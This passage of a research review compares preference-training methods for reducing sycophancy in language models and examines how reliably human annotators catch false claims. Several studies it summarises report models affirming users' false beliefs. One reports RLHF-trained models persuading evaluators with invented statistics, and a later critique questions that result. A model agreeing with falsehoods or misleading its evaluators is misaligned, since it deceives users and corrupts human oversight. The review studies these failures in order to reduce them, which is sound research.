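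In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests. The models already refused most of them, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. After training, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate instead. Pairs of two refusals, or of two compliant responses, tended to have higher scores than pairs with one of each.

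For sycophancy, the pairs to keep would be those in which one response agrees with the false claim and the other corrects it. If an editor only polishes a response that already corrects the claim, both responses in the pair are corrections, as in the example of "No" and "Never". Pairs that contrast agreement with correction also determine whether a reward model learns to favour agreement.

### Losses with an anchor

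Another remedy is to make the loss depend on what happens to each response separately. Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the preferred and the rejected response. Both start at zero, and a negative value means that the response has become less probable. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

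APO-zero, a form of anchored preference optimisation (APO), pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down. APO-down pushes both down, but the rejected one further. The same gap of 2 between the responses can arise when the preferred response has gained and the rejected one has lost, or when both have lost.

| Outcome | DPO loss | APO-zero loss | APO-down loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_w=1,\ r_l=-1$ | 0.13 | −0.46 | −0.15 |
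| $r_w=-1,\ r_l=-3$ | 0.13 | −0.22 | −0.61 |

DPO assigns the same loss to both outcomes, while APO-zero assigns a lower loss to the first and APO-down to the second. The APO-zero loss is zero at the start of training, and even the second outcome lowers it, so APO-zero discourages displacement without ruling it out.

The right training objective depends on whether the preferred responses are better than what the policy already writes. If they are, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero. If the policy already writes better responses than both in the pair, making either more likely would do harm, so APO-down is the better choice.

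They tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. With GPT-4-turbo's revisions as the preferred responses, APO-zero raised the best score during training by 7.65 points, DPO raised it by 0.55, and APO-down lowered it by 1.05. On a later version of the test, APO-zero gained 5.95 points and DPO gained 5.05, so APO-zero's large advantage in the first result may be partly due to the questions used. APO-down failed on both versions.

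In another comparison, the stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, wrote a fresh answer instead of revising the model's own, so the two responses in each pair were no longer close. DPO on these pairs lowered the best score by 5 points on the first version of the test and 3.1 on the second. This is better evidence for revision than the Elo ratings, because GPT-4-turbo supplied the preferred text in both cases. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of small edits from that of large ones, and the test measured general ability rather than sycophancy.

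CH-Wang and colleagues chose the opposite loss, APO-down, which did best on their validation data for every kind of edited pair. A stepwise version fixes one fault but leaves the later ones in place, so raising its probability would also reinforce those faults. If an annotator has corrected the lightning myth but not yet the advice about the oak, APO-zero would make the whole half-corrected response more likely. This can't be the full explanation, since APO-down also did best for full rewrites. In those pairs, the model itself had written the preferred text and had already been fine-tuned on it, so there may have been little benefit in raising its probability further.

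In a sycophancy dataset, whether a human correction is better than the policy's normal output could vary by prompt. The correction is better when the policy usually agrees with the myth, but a hasty one may be worse when the policy usually corrects the myth in good prose. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that future work could choose the loss for each pair.

DPO-Positive, a 2024 variant, keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less probable than under the reference model. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as aimed particularly at pairs with a small edit distance. A related fix adds an ordinary fine-tuning term on the preferred response. In the refusal experiment, this term prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering the pairs did.

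These additions can hurt performance on ordinary preference data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tried two fixes for displacement on UltraFeedback, a general dataset, and the resulting models scored roughly half as high as those trained with plain DPO. The two responses in most pairs in such a dataset are far apart, so the fixes may be addressing a problem that rarely arises there.

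The pairs in *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) are much closer to corrections. Their models extract information from text into structured records, and a wrong record may differ from the right one by a single label. They argue that DPO then spreads its effect over irrelevant formatting and can lower the probability of the correct label even as the gap between the right and wrong records grows. Their loss adds a fine-tuning term only for preferred tokens the model is unsure about. On a dataset of scientific abstracts, it improved labels and links by a relative 11.6% over fine-tuning alone and beat the other DPO variants they tried. But a myth, unlike a label, can be corrected in many ways, so the model could become less likely to give one correction and more likely to give an equally good one.

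### Weights without an annotator

Dense DPO takes its weights from the annotator's edits, but most recent token-weighting methods have only whole-response labels and must estimate which words matter. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, match the two responses by meaning and give more weight to the pairs of tokens that carry the difference. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) weights each token mainly by how strongly it affects the model's prediction. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, ask the model to judge the pair and give more weight to the words it attends to. Saini and colleagues use a much simpler method, dropping the most frequent tokens from the score. In their own tests on Qwen2.5-7B, plain DPO won 49.7%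 of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, four other token-level methods won between 49.9% and 51.4%, and theirs won 52.8%. On Arena-Hard, all six methods scored between 52.1% and 53.4%. The gains are small, and both benchmarks test general quality. *BALTO* (2026) is closer to segment feedback because a second model marks the false spans in responses that the policy writes during training, but it uses reinforcement learning and targets invented facts.

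A general rule for finding important words can fail on a particular correction. Saini and colleagues remove a list of frequent tokens that includes "can" and "is". In "Lightning can strike the same place more than once", the word "can" is a large part of the correction. Their method would give it no direct weight, but an annotator's edit would correctly identify it.

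## An experiment on sycophancy with edited responses and weighted words

Lai and colleagues combine two of these ideas to reduce sycophancy. They train on pairs of responses that differ by small edits and give extra weight to the words that differ. They study therapy dialogue with autistic children, and a language model writes the edits. Still, of the experiments described so far, this one comes closest to testing whether correcting segments reduces agreement with false claims.

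### Planting the child's reply and editing the therapist's

The dialogues follow applied behaviour analysis, a therapy that breaks a skill into small steps. The therapist asks a question or gives an instruction and praises a correct response. After a wrong response, the therapist withholds praise, repeats the question or instruction and offers help. If the therapist says "That's right" when a child says apples are blue, the child may learn something false.

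Lai and colleagues took 500 real dialogue histories from the training set and 100 from the test set of ASD-iLLM-8K, a Chinese dataset of real and synthetic therapy sessions. For each history, GPT-4.1 wrote two replacements for the child's last reply. One confidently stated a factual error, and the other evaded the question, for example "I want candy" when the therapist had asked about the colour of an apple.

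A therapist model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on the same dataset, responded to each planted reply, and GPT-4.1 judged the response. A response failed if it affirmed the error, praised or reassured the child without correcting him, or followed him to the new topic. GPT-4.1 then made a pair from each response by changing a failed one as little as possible to make it acceptable, or by editing a fault into one that passed. The acceptable version was the preferred half of the pair, and the faulty version was the rejected half.

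When annotators correct responses, they only remove faults, so the editor's words are always in the preferred response. Here GPT-4.1's words appear in some preferred and some rejected responses, which should weaken the effect that Blank and colleagues found, where a policy learned sycophancy from the difference between two writers. The therapist model passed 58% of the test prompts, so its unedited response was probably preferred in somewhat more than half of the training pairs.

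An expert with four years' experience in autism therapy then removed the roughly 9% of pairs that broke the therapy's rules. This left 912 pairs for training (473 with a false answer and 439 with an evasion) and 182 for testing (91 of each kind). Ordinary annotation projects have no such filter. Because the experiment used mostly sound corrections, it can't show what happens when annotators miss the error.

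### A loss that weights the rejected response

The method is called TD-DPO, for token-level difference DPO. To separate edited from shared text, it finds the longest stretch that occurs in both responses, sets that aside as shared, and repeats the search in what remains. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}-\beta\sum_{t}w_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}\right)\right]$$

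with $w_t=2$ for edited tokens and $w_t=0.5$ for shared ones. The weights apply only to the rejected response $y_l$. Every token of the preferred response $y_w$ keeps a weight of 1, as in ordinary DPO. (RLHF-V's dense DPO, by contrast, weights the corrected words in both responses.)

Suppose the rejected response is "You said blue. That's right." and the preferred one is "You said blue. Try again." Ordinary DPO pushes "That's right" down and "Try again" up with equal weight, and the two terms for "You said blue" cancel. TD-DPO pushes "That's right" down twice as hard. It also leaves "You said blue" with a net weight of $1-0.5=+0.5$, so training makes the shared opening more likely.

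Lai and colleagues say that the lower weight protects shared words from needless updates. The formula does the reverse for shared words before the first edit, so their explanation can hold only for those after it. The upward push on the probability of the opening words may still be useful because, like the anchored losses, it counters DPO's tendency to make both responses less probable.

### Results on three models

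Lai and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on the therapy dataset and then trained each with several preference losses on the same 912 pairs. The table gives the non-sycophancy rate on the 182 test prompts, as judged by GPT-4.1. The last two columns, the only ones that measure sycophancy in the narrow sense, count failures on the 91 prompts with a false answer. These counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

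| Model | Therapy fine-tuning only | DPO | TD-DPO | Failures on false answers, DPO | Failures on false answers, TD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Chinese-8B-Chat | 61.0% | 78.6% | 88.5% | 18 | 11 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 63.7% | 79.7% | 89.0% | 21 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.2% | 86.8% | 92.3% | 14 | 9 |

TD-DPO passed 18 more prompts than DPO on Llama, 17 more on Yi and 10 more on Qwen. With 182 prompts, the gaps on Llama and Yi are larger than chance would normally produce, but the gap on Qwen is not. A human expert who judged the same outputs found similar gaps on all three models. DeepSeek-V4, the third judge, found a gap of only three prompts on Qwen, where it rated another token-weighting method slightly above TD-DPO.

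Most of the improvement over therapy fine-tuning came from preference training itself, and showing the model what to avoid helped more than weighting the words. On Qwen, fine-tuning on the therapy dataset gave 106 passes out of 182. Further fine-tuning on only the preferred responses of the 912 pairs gave 124, DPO on both responses gave 158, and TD-DPO, which also weights the words, gave 168.

The comparison may also favour TD-DPO. Lai and colleagues chose the weights 2 and 0.5 after comparing non-sycophancy rates for many combinations, and they mention no validation set, so they probably tuned the weights on the test prompts. They also used the same learning rate, number of epochs and $\beta$ for all methods, but settings that suit one loss may not suit another.

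The test doesn't require a correction, which a user with a false belief would often need. A therapist model passes if it just repeats its question, because the therapy calls for neutral feedback and a second try. Every test prompt also contains a wrong or evasive reply, so a model that never affirmed anything would score 100%.

Human evaluation of longer dialogues partly addresses this second weakness. GPT-4o played autistic children in 50 dialogues of 20 turns, and three clinicians rated the therapist models on a scale from 0 to 4. The TD-DPO model scored 3.27 for adherence to the therapy's rules, the closest to the score of real therapists. The clinicians ranked the models similarly but agreed only moderately on the scores.

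The standard is also specific to this therapy. GPT-4o passed 25.8% of the test prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, passed 56.0%. Some of their failures may be kind remarks such as "It's okay", which would be harmless in many other conversations.

### Repetition and the end of the response

DPO made the Qwen model wordier and more repetitive. In one test dialogue, the child says that excavators have wings. The model with only therapy fine-tuning agrees and asks another question. The DPO model corrects the child, then asks "What type of machine is it?" over and over. The TD-DPO model corrects him and stops.

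Across the benchmark, responses averaged 9.5 tokens after therapy fine-tuning, 17.8 after DPO and 7.8 after TD-DPO. Lai and colleagues measured repetition as the share of four-token sequences that had already occurred in the same response. This share rose from 1.0% to 4.1% with DPO and fell to 0.3% with TD-DPO. About 10% of the DPO responses ran to 30 tokens or more, so a fairly small number of responses that repeat themselves may account for much of the change.

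On ordinary therapy dialogues, TD-DPO kept responses at about their earlier length, 10.3 tokens, while DPO nearly doubled them to 19.3. But TD-DPO did not fully preserve what the model had learned. The model's repetition rate rose from 0.6% to 0.9%, and it assigned lower probability to the therapists' actual replies. SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for length, stayed closer to the original model on these measures, but its non-sycophancy rate on Qwen was only 77.5%.

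Lai and colleagues connect the repetition to the marker that ends a model's response. They gave each model a complete reference response and measured the probability it assigned to the marker at that point. Compared with the fine-tuned model, the probability was much lower for the DPO model and similar for the TD-DPO model.

In the training pairs, the preferred responses average 16.3 characters and the rejected ones 12.8, so DPO often penalises a model for stopping early. TD-DPO halves that penalty if the code treats the end marker as shared text. In that case, part of its advantage may have little to do with locating sycophancy.

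### Separating the effects of the weights

Variants of the loss help to separate these effects. Lai and colleagues applied the weights of 2 and 0.5 only to the preferred response in one variant and to both responses in another. In a third, they gave shared words no weight in either response. All figures in the table are for Qwen. The weights determine the net push, which applies to shared words before the first edit.

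| Loss | Shared-word weight, preferred / rejected | Net push on shared opening | Non-sycophancy rate | Average tokens | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on preferred response only | 0.5 / 1 | −0.5 | 80.8% | 17.2 | 5.3% |
| DPO | 1 / 1 | 0 | 86.8% | 17.8 | 4.1% |
| Weights on both responses | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 90.1% | 11.0 | 1.4% |
| Shared words masked | 0 / 0 | 0 | 87.9% | 9.3 | 0.5% |
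| TD-DPO (weights on rejected response only) | 1 / 0.5 | +0.5 | 92.3% | 7.8 | 0.3% |

Masking the shared words makes the feedback as local as possible, since only the edited words receive a direct signal. It produced non-sycophantic responses on two more of the 182 prompts than DPO did. It affected the language much more, cutting repetition from 4.1% to 0.5%. On this evidence, concentrating on the edited words does more to protect the rest of the response than to reduce sycophancy.

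Among the three losses that leave the shared opening alone, repetition falls as the weight on shared words falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0. This supports the view of Lai and colleagues that updates to shared text cause the damage. Of all the losses, the lopsided one that pushes the shared opening down produces the most repetition, and TD-DPO, the lopsided one that pushes it up, produces the least.

TD-DPO's lead over masking might therefore come from its upward push on shared text, which resembles additional ordinary fine-tuning. CPO, another method tested, adds a fine-tuning term on the preferred response without singling out any words. It passed only three fewer prompts than TD-DPO on Llama, but 14 fewer on Yi and 21 fewer on Qwen, so extra fine-tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, with one reported result per variant, differences of a few prompts can't show which part of the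 loss is responsible for TD-DPO's lead.

### Small edits against free rewrites

DPO and TD-DPO used the same training pairs, so the main results compare two ways of using corrections but don't compare corrections with whole-response labels. Lai and colleagues came closer to that comparison in another test, in which they removed every mention of minimal editing from GPT-4.1's instructions and let it rewrite the responses freely.

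On average, the similarity between the two responses in a pair fell from 37% to 22%, and the preferred responses grew from 16.3 to 22.8 characters. DPO's non-sycophancy rate on Qwen fell from 86.8% to 84.1%, a drop of five prompts out of 182. TD-DPO's rate fell by eight prompts.

| Method | Passes with minimal edits | Passes with free rewrites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 158 | 153 | 5 |
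| SimPO | 141 | 138 | 3 |
| ConfPO | 128 | 122 | 6 |
| OTPO | 164 | 162 | 2 |
| CPO | 147 | 138 | 9 |
| ORPO | 128 | 124 | 4 |
| SPPO | 154 | 150 | 4 |
| TD-DPO | 168 | 160 | 8 |

None of the eight differences is convincing on its own, but all are in the same direction. They aren't independent, because every method used the same two datasets and test prompts, so a peculiarity of either dataset would affect all of them. Most likely, keeping edits small helps slightly, by about three percentage points on average.

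Smaller edits did not consistently improve the language. Repetition on the benchmark fell slightly for DPO, from 4.6% to 4.1%, but rose from 0.6% to 1.9% for OTPO, which weights words by matching the meaning of the two responses. The paper's free-rewrite results for DPO on ordinary therapy dialogues are all identical to those on the benchmark, which looks like a copying error.

The choice of editor mattered more than the size of the edits. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the edits instead of GPT-4.1, TD-DPO's rate on Qwen fell from 92.3% to 89.6%. With Qwen2.5-32B, it fell to 85.7%, slightly below ordinary DPO's rate with GPT-4.1's edits. Yet Qwen2.5-32B had changed the least text, leaving the two halves 43% similar. GPT-4.1 may have written better corrections, but it also judged the results and may have favoured responses that resembled its own edits.

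In every pair, including those in the free-rewrite condition, one response is a model's original and the other is a rewrite of it. No group trained on choices between separately written responses, and no human wrote the corrections.

### Multiple-choice questions with a user's suggestion

Lai and colleagues also tried their method on the Sycophancy Answer Assessment (SAA) dataset from *Self-Augmented Preference Alignment for Sycophancy Reduction in LLMs* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2025). Each item is a multiple-choice question in which the user suggests an answer. If the suggestion is wrong, the preferred response is the correct option and the rejected one is the user's. If the suggestion is right, the preferred response accepts it and the rejected one is another option, so a model can't score well by always contradicting the user.

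In what they call a test of transfer, Lai and colleagues applied their method to SAA, training Qwen afresh on 90% of the items they kept and testing it on the rest. Qwen answered 73.5% correctly when trained with TD-DPO and 70.8% when trained with DPO. Those percentages match 191 and 184 correct answers out of 260, a difference of seven questions.

The small gain is expected, since two answers that differ mainly in the chosen option share few words for the weights to protect, as Lai and colleagues note. They report only accuracy and a related score, and no result for Qwen before training on SAA, so the test doesn't show how much either method reduced sycophancy. A wrong answer could also come from missing knowledge rather than sycophancy.

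### Reducing sycophancy with whole-response pairs

Segment corrections need to improve on whole-response training that already targets sycophancy. Khan and colleagues used DPO to do this in a 2024 conference paper, and *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) shows how well it can work. The 2026 paper used trivia questions in which the user states a belief and asks whether it is right. When the belief was false, the preferred response disagreed and gave the correct answer, and the rejected one said yes. When the belief was true, the preferred response agreed.

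After DPO on 1,000 such pairs, the sycophancy rate fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. The evaluation used only 100 pairs per model, but changes of 26 and 24 points are too large to dismiss. Each pair contained one response that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user, and the preference labels came from an answer key, not from people marking segments.

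Chen and colleagues also obtained their labels from known answers. They used two other training methods, ORPO and PPO, although Lai and colleagues cite the work as an application of DPO. In their first experiment, they trained four models of about seven billion parameters on 10,000 general preference pairs. After this training, all four lost more accuracy than before when a user suggested a wrong answer. Adding 1,000 SAA pairs to the same training reduced that loss in most of them. Overall accuracy changed little, rising by about one point in three models, and only one of those rises was statistically significant.

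The paper's second experiment used PPO to train Llama-3.1-8B. After training on SAA, a wrong suggestion lowered the model's accuracy by 5.6 points and a correct one raised it by 16.0. When Llama wrote the training questions itself, the effects were 0.2 and 11.6 points. The paper doesn't give these figures for Llama before training, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Still, after training on its own questions without human feedback, Llama lost almost no accuracy to wrong suggestions, at least on multiple-choice questions.

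Correct labels do not prevent sycophancy if most of the data concern something else. Blank and colleagues had a language model check the general preference pairs used to train OLMo-3-7B with DPO. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed the user's premise, that response was preferred 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. The labels favoured truth in both cases, but DPO still made the model more sycophantic.

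Six other contrastive losses, including both forms of anchored preference optimisation, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised it less than half as much as DPO, but it still rose, so changing the loss would not have solved this problem. The results also suggest that a developer who adds a few hundred careful corrections to a large general dataset should measure sycophancy after training on the mixture, because the rest of the data may counteract the corrections.

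### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares human corrections of segments with human labels of whole responses when the responses address users' false claims, and it isn't clear that anyone has published such a comparison. Annotators would need to judge the same model's responses under both procedures, and both training runs would need to start from the same model.

An experiment by Sharma and colleagues can serve as a baseline. For each misconception in the experiment, five crowd-workers chose between a sycophantic and a truthful response. The workers were not the users who held the misconception, so Sharma and colleagues expected the workers' choices to be more reliable than those of real users. A new study could repeat this task with one group and have a second, randomly assigned group correct the sycophantic responses.

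It is important to collect both kinds of feedback afresh because Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that how strongly preference data favours agreement depends partly on the annotation protocol. An old dataset of choices would differ from new corrections in too many ways besides the kind of feedback.

At least five groups of training data would be useful.

| Training data | Reason for including it |
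|---|---|
| Human choices between two responses | Current practice |
| The same choices, without those that an answer key contradicts | Removes annotators' mistakes from the baseline |
| Human corrections of single segments | The proposed remedy |
| The same corrections, without those that an answer key contradicts | Removes annotators' mistakes from the remedy |
| The model's own revisions, made without human marks | Shows whether revision alone would have been enough |

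The first and third groups should receive equal annotation time, since correcting a response takes longer than choosing one. The second and fourth should contain equal numbers of pairs, so that neither benefits from more data. Training the correction groups with both ordinary and weighted DPO would separate the effect of the corrections from that of the loss. A further control could shuffle the labels, as *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* does, to show what preference training changes when the labels carry no information.

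The prompts should include both true and false claims, and cover only facts the model can already state correctly. For testing, researchers could reuse the 100 false-premise questions of Tang and colleagues, which come with written corrections. Their judge records separately whether a reply asserts the premise and whether it includes the correct fact. These separate scores would reveal a model that had learned to omit the myth without correcting it, which a simple non-sycophancy rate can miss.

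One hundred questions would be too few on their own. A study would need about 590 test prompts for each trained model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 87% to 92%, roughly the gap between DPO and TD-DPO on Qwen. Fewer would be enough if the models tended to fail on the same prompts. The study would also need several training runs per group, because a single run can't show how much results vary by chance.

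Comparing the two filtered groups would show why corrections beat choices, if they do. If corrections still win after an answer key has removed the mistakes from both groups, then training works better when the model is shown where the error is. If corrections win only in the unfiltered data, the advantage comes from annotators judging a single claim more accurately than a whole response.

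## How well annotators find the errors

An annotator can fail on the lightning response for three reasons. He may not know that lightning can strike the same place twice. He may have known it, or half known it, but changed his mind after reading a confident response. Or he may see the error but mark different words from the ones another annotator would choose. Extra annotators can make up for a careless mark, but they don't help with a myth that most of them believe.

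### Not knowing that the claim is false

The crowd-worker experiment by Sharma and colleagues is the closest test of this on sycophancy in the narrow sense. For each of the 266 misconceptions, five workers compared the sycophantic response with the truthful one that explained the error, for a total of 1,330 comparisons. The researchers told the workers not to check facts elsewhere, in order to test how well people can supervise a model on subjects outside their expertise.

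The workers tended to prefer the truthful response, but less reliably when the false claim was harder to spot. The claims were divided into eight levels of difficulty based on Claude 2's estimates of how probable each one is. One of the easiest is that sound can travel through a vacuum. The hardest include that all cells have a nucleus and that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational. Anyone who remembers that $\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{2}=2$ can reject the last claim, but most people would have to look it up.

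Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true. The six easiest levels contain about that many, so most of the scale covers claims that the model firmly rejected. People also did worse towards the hard end, so they seem to be unsure about roughly the same claims as the model. If so, a developer who collects corrections only on facts that the model gets right under neutral questioning will also tend to pick claims that annotators can judge.

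The experiment measures more than the workers' ignorance. The researchers asked which response was better, not which was true, so some workers may have knowingly chosen the more pleasant one. They had also instructed the model to deceive subtly and avoid obvious untruths when writing the sycophantic responses, so a worker who chose the myth might have already believed it or might have been convinced by the argument. Asking workers about the claim alone before showing them any response would have distinguished prior belief from persuasion.

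### One vote or five

Sharma and colleagues report both the average single vote and the majority vote of the five workers, and they suggest pooling more people's preferences as one way to improve a reward model. How much this helps depends on how often a single worker is right. If each of five workers independently chooses the truthful response with probability $p$, the majority chooses it with probability

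$$p^5+5p^4(1-p)+10p^3(1-p)^2$$

If individual workers are right about a claim 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time, and at 45% the majority falls to 41%. Voting therefore makes labels more accurate on easy misconceptions and slightly less accurate on claims that most people get wrong. An average over all the misconceptions can hide this difference.

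Majority voting works badly for segment marks because an annotator who notices nothing leaves no mark, which counts as a vote for "no error". Suppose each annotator has a 30% chance of noticing the lightning myth. A majority of five would mark it only 16% of the time, about half as often as a single annotator. If one mark were enough, the five would catch it 83% of the time. But if each annotator also wrongly marks 5% of sound sentences, the one-mark rule would flag 23% of them, so the rule is useful only if someone then checks the flagged sentences.

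### Confident responses

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides factual errors. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. Crowd-workers then marked, yes or no, whether a response contained each of several types of error, including factual ones. The researchers annotated 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

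| Style of response | According to crowd-workers | According to the researchers | Workers' rate relative to researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages appear to come from samples of only about 50 to 60 responses per style, so the differences they found between styles could be due to chance. The gap between the workers and the researchers is too large to be due to chance, at least for the assertive responses and the ones with no instruction.

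Some of the gap may come from how Hosking and colleagues combined the workers' answers. In their main set-up, they collected four annotations of each response and used the most common answer as the label, counting ties as half. If each worker noticed 30% of the errors, this rule would record about 22%. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased.

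The workers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of responses, which rewarded speed and probably discouraged checking. The median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker probably spent less than three minutes reviewing two responses for a list of possible errors.

Hosking and colleagues also found that workers' overall impression of a response affected their judgement of its facts. They showed some workers responses that a model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the responses irrelevant but did not change whether their statements were true, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The workers still reported more factual errors in these responses. This is a reason to doubt that annotators will judge a claim on its merits just because they have to judge it separately. However, the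 workers did not have to point to a particular sentence, and having to do so might have made them more careful.

Another result supports asking annotators about errors explicitly. Workers who first checked a response for errors gave overall scores that matched those errors more closely than the scores of workers who only rated quality. Those who only rated quality gave factual errors much less weight than a refusal to answer.

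None of these responses dealt with a user's false claim. Tone could have a stronger effect in a sycophantic response, because the annotator reads the false claim twice, once from the user and once from the model. Training can also pass annotators' preference for style on to models. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* offers preliminary evidence that a model trained on human preferences sounds more assertive than other models of similar perceived quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes reward models and automatic judges that preferred the more structured response 89.5% of the time, and links such biases to an imbalance in the human choices used for training.

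### Does training make errors harder to spot?

If annotators reward what convinces them, training could make a model's errors more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of whom said they were teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test inputs. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

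The researchers compared each model before and after PPO training. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong output, counting only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task | Reward used in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions | Trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions | Trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
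| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task. On the passage questions, the trained models were better at inventing or selecting convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. In one example, the model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics had settled the matter. A sycophantic model could similarly defend the lightning myth by inventing a study of struck oaks.

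A later review by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on these increases. They examined the code and concluded that major bugs may have produced much of the result by making the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The reported rise of 24 percentage points is therefore not an established effect of preference training, though the reviewers don't dispute the general point that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

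The reported bugs concern the training, so the figures from before it should be less affected, but they are still discouraging. On the passage questions, evaluators guessing at random would have accepted half of the wrong answers, and the actual evaluators accepted 41% to 47%. The three-minute time limit probably explains much of this, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words, which few people can read in that time. Access to a source helps annotators little if they have no time to read it.

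Wen and colleagues asked annotators only to judge the whole output. They suggest that future work should test whether fine-grained feedback is more robust to persuasive errors. Marking sentences might help if it forces annotators to look for the source of each statistic. But it might make no difference, because an annotator who trusts an invented statistic has no reason to mark it.

More recent evidence suggests that annotators' preferences are themselves unstable. In an experiment in Wenbin Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people compared unfamiliar texts, and the experimenter secretly swapped some of their stated preferences. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. People who hardly remember which text they preferred may invent reasons for their choice afterwards, so this is a reason to collect segment marks before the overall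 choice, as CH-Wang and colleagues did. The experiment did not test agreement with false claims, and it doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

### Agreement on where the error is

Annotators who all recognise the lightning myth may still mark different words. One might mark "You're right", another "never strikes the same place twice", and a third the whole sentence. In their study of fine-grained rewards, Wu and colleagues had two workers annotate each of 300 answers. The workers seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of an error but agreed much more often on whether a given unit of text contained one.

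| Judgement | Agreement | Expected by chance | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sub-sentence contain irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text? | 83% | 50% | 0.7 |
| Does the sentence contain a factual error? | 92% | 57% | 0.8 |
| Does the response leave out information? | 85% | 63% | 0.6 |

The last two columns are estimates based on how common each fault is in the dataset. If 32% of sentences contain a factual error, two workers who marked sentences at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time. Kappa measures how much of the gap between this chance level and perfect agreement the workers closed. If factual errors were rarer among the 300 answers than in the whole dataset, the chance level would be higher and the kappa of 0.8 would be somewhat lower.

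The workers agreed well, but under favorable conditions. The researchers had picked them from about 70 submissions and kept giving them feedback on their work. Every worker had the source passages and a human-written answer. None of the answers involved a user's false belief. Annotators who have to judge the lightning myth from memory would probably agree less.

Wu and colleagues observed higher agreement on each type of error than on choices between responses, which they attribute to the more concrete definitions. CH-Wang and colleagues found nearly the opposite. When four annotators worked on the same 100 items, they agreed moderately on which of two responses was better, with a kappa of 0.47, but their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. The difference in instructions probably explains the conflict. Wu and colleagues asked for every error of a defined type and counted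 agreement per sentence, while CH-Wang and colleagues asked people to highlight what they liked or disliked and compared the exact highlights.

CH-Wang and colleagues reply that low overlap does not necessarily mean that annotators disagree. Nobody asked the annotators to mark everything, so one might accept another's marks without having made them. For example, if a long answer has 20 passages that a reader could object to, and two annotators each mark five of them at random, they will share only one or two marks on average, even if they would agree on all 20. Showing annotators each other's marks and asking whether they endorse them would test this explanation directly.

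The reply is more convincing for matters of taste than for facts. An annotator may leave a clumsy phrase unmarked because they had more important complaints. But if they leave the lightning myth unmarked, they have missed an error that could get the user killed, and their other marks don't make up for that.

Counting by sentence removes the disagreement over the words "You're right", since all three marks fall within the first sentence, but it leaves open whether the advice about the oak, which depends on the myth, is also faulty.

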